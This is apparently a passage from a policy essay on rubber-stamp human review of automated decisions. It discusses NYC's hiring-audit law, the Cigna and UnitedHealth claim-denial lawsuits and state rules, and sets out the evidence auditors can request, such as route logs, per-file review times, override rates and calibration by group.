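New York City's Local Law 144 is an example of a rule that leaves organisations to judge for themselves whether it applies to them. Since July 2023, the city has required employers to get an independent bias audit each year for certain hiring software, publish a summary and notify candidates. The law covers a tool only if it substantially assists or replaces human discretion. Under the city's rules, a tool does this if the employer relies on its score alone, gives the score more weight than any other criterion, or lets it overrule conclusions reached in other ways.

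An employer that gives the score 30% of the weight, the CV 35% and an interview 35% could conclude that the law doesn't apply. Yet if most candidates do about equally well on their CVs and interviews, the score will determine who gets the job.

Lucas Wright and colleagues checked 391 employers for a study published in 2024 and found that 18 had posted an audit and 13 had posted a notice to candidates. They called the result "null compliance", because an outsider can't tell whether the other employers broke the law, used no such software or had decided they were exempt because their recruiters had enough discretion.

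The city's enforcement agency did little to find out. The state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the agency had received only two complaints in two years. The agency reviewed 32 companies and found one possible violation, but the comptroller's auditors found at least 17 when they looked at the same companies. Candidates rarely complain because they seldom know that software scored them.

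To reduce this problem, the city could require any employer that claims an exemption but scores candidates with software to file the weights it uses and the share of candidates it hired against the tool's ranking. A false filing would then be a violation in itself.

### Health insurers and the unread refusal

American health insurers offer the best-known example of review in name only. Many states allow only a doctor to refuse a claim on medical grounds. In 2023, the news organisation ProPublica reported that the insurer Cigna used a system that compared each claim's diagnosis with a list of approved tests and treatments. The system passed mismatches to a company doctor, who signed off the refusals in batches. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 claims this way, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

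Cigna replied that the system handled only routine, low-cost items after patients had received care, and that it sped up payment. If the list is right, a doctor who spent ten minutes on such a claim might well reach the same decision. But some patients have an unusual reason for a test, and only someone who opened the file would see it.

Patients sued Cigna, and in March 2025 a federal judge in California let part of their case continue. Their insurance plans left decisions on medical necessity to a medical director, and the judge found it plausible that Cigna had interpreted that wording too broadly by letting an algorithm do the director's work.

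Families have sued UnitedHealth over software that predicts how long older patients will need care after leaving hospital. They allege that the company cut off care when the predicted period ended, regardless of what the patients' own doctors said. UnitedHealth says the tool is only a guide and doesn't make coverage decisions. In February 2025, a federal judge in Minnesota dismissed most of the claims because Medicare law overrides them, but let the contract claims go ahead. Those claims rest on company documents that told members clinical staff and physicians would make coverage decisions. The judge did not rule on what the insurer had actually done.

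Both cases survived because of promises in the insurers' policies. Insurers could rewrite those promises, so legislators have started to regulate the review directly. Since January 2025, California has barred insurers from letting AI refuse care on medical grounds and has required a qualified professional to consider the patient's own history. Federal guidance for private Medicare plans similarly lets software assist but requires decisions to reflect the individual patient. An Arizona law that took effect in July 2026 comes closest to addressing the problem, because it requires a medical director to review each refusal on medical grounds individually, use independent judgment and not rely solely on anyone else's recommendation.

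None of these rules sets a minimum time, and a doctor could satisfy the wording of all three in a few seconds if nobody checked. The companies that reviewers work for can also profit from refusals. In January 2026, Medicare began a pilot in six states in which technology companies screen requests for certain treatments and earn a share of the savings from care that Medicare doesn't pay for. Clinicians must make every refusal, but they work for these companies.

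### What an auditor should ask for

The auditor should ask for four kinds of evidence. Each has a weakness that another can partly cover.

#### Logs by route

For every case, the log should show the model version, the score, the threshold in force, the route, each request for documents and the final result, including "gave up". Without a "gave up" result, the 60 applicants who dropped out in the opening example would not be counted.

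An institution can falsify a log by deleting withdrawn cases or by relabelling deferrals as "awaiting information". The auditor can draw 100 names from a source that the routing team doesn't control, such as the emails confirming receipt of an application, and look for them in the log. If the institution had deleted 5% of cases, a sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one deleted case. A sudden rise in deferrals for one group can have an innocent cause, such as an advertising campaign that brought in many first-time borrowers.

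#### Time per review

Average times are nearly useless here, as the example of the bank employee's five minutes showed. The auditor needs the time spent on each file, split by route, group and whether the result was an approval or a refusal.

Staff can inflate recorded review times by leaving files open while they do something else. Impossible totals reveal this, such as when a reviewer logs ten minutes on each of 200 files in one day, which adds up to more than 33 hours. Records of which documents the reviewer opened are harder to fake than a timer. A short review can be adequate, since an underwriter can see in seconds that an application has no signature. The auditor should therefore compare times for similar files and read some of the quickest refusals.

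#### Override rates

The override rate is the share of cases in which the reviewer departs from the software's recommendation. A rate near zero may mean that reviewers approve everything unread, or that the software is usually right. Canadian visa officers agreed with 99% of the automatic approvals they checked blind, so a low override rate alone is weak evidence that reviewers aren't reading the cases.

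Managers who know that an auditor will check the override rate can set a quota, which staff will meet with trivial changes, such as lowering a loan by £10. Appeal results, by contrast, can make an institution look worse than it is. The complaint against UnitedHealth alleges that over 90% of appealed refusals were reversed, but also that only about 0.2% of patients appealed. Those few probably had unusually strong cases, so the figure doesn't mean that nine in ten of all refusals were wrong.

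An organisation that adds past cases to reviewers' queues to track their accuracy can also use those cases to better test whether reviewers read the files. The auditor could reverse the software's recommendation on 50 of them, spread across groups and across confident and uncertain cases. A reviewer who reads the files should catch most of the reversals, while one who only signs will catch almost none. The organisation has to make sure that decisions made in the test don't affect real people.

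#### Calibration by group

This is the main test for false uncertainty, but it can fail if the auditor compares the wrong groups. Suppose people under 35 make up 30% of loan applicants. The 2.2% of applicants whom the lender targeted in the loan experiment would then be about 7% of that age group, and their 34-point gap would average out to about 2.5 points across the whole group. An auditor who compared only age bands might attribute that smaller gap to chance.

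The auditor can search for the affected people instead of guessing who they are. One way is to train a simple model on half of the reference cases to predict, from the application form, where the lender's model is right more often than its confidence implies. If the same pattern holds in the other half, it is unlikely to be due to chance. The auditor also needs the right answers for people the system deferred, and the lender won't have them for applicants it wore down until they gave up. The auditor may have to get their repayment records from other lenders, with the applicants' consent, or from a credit agency.
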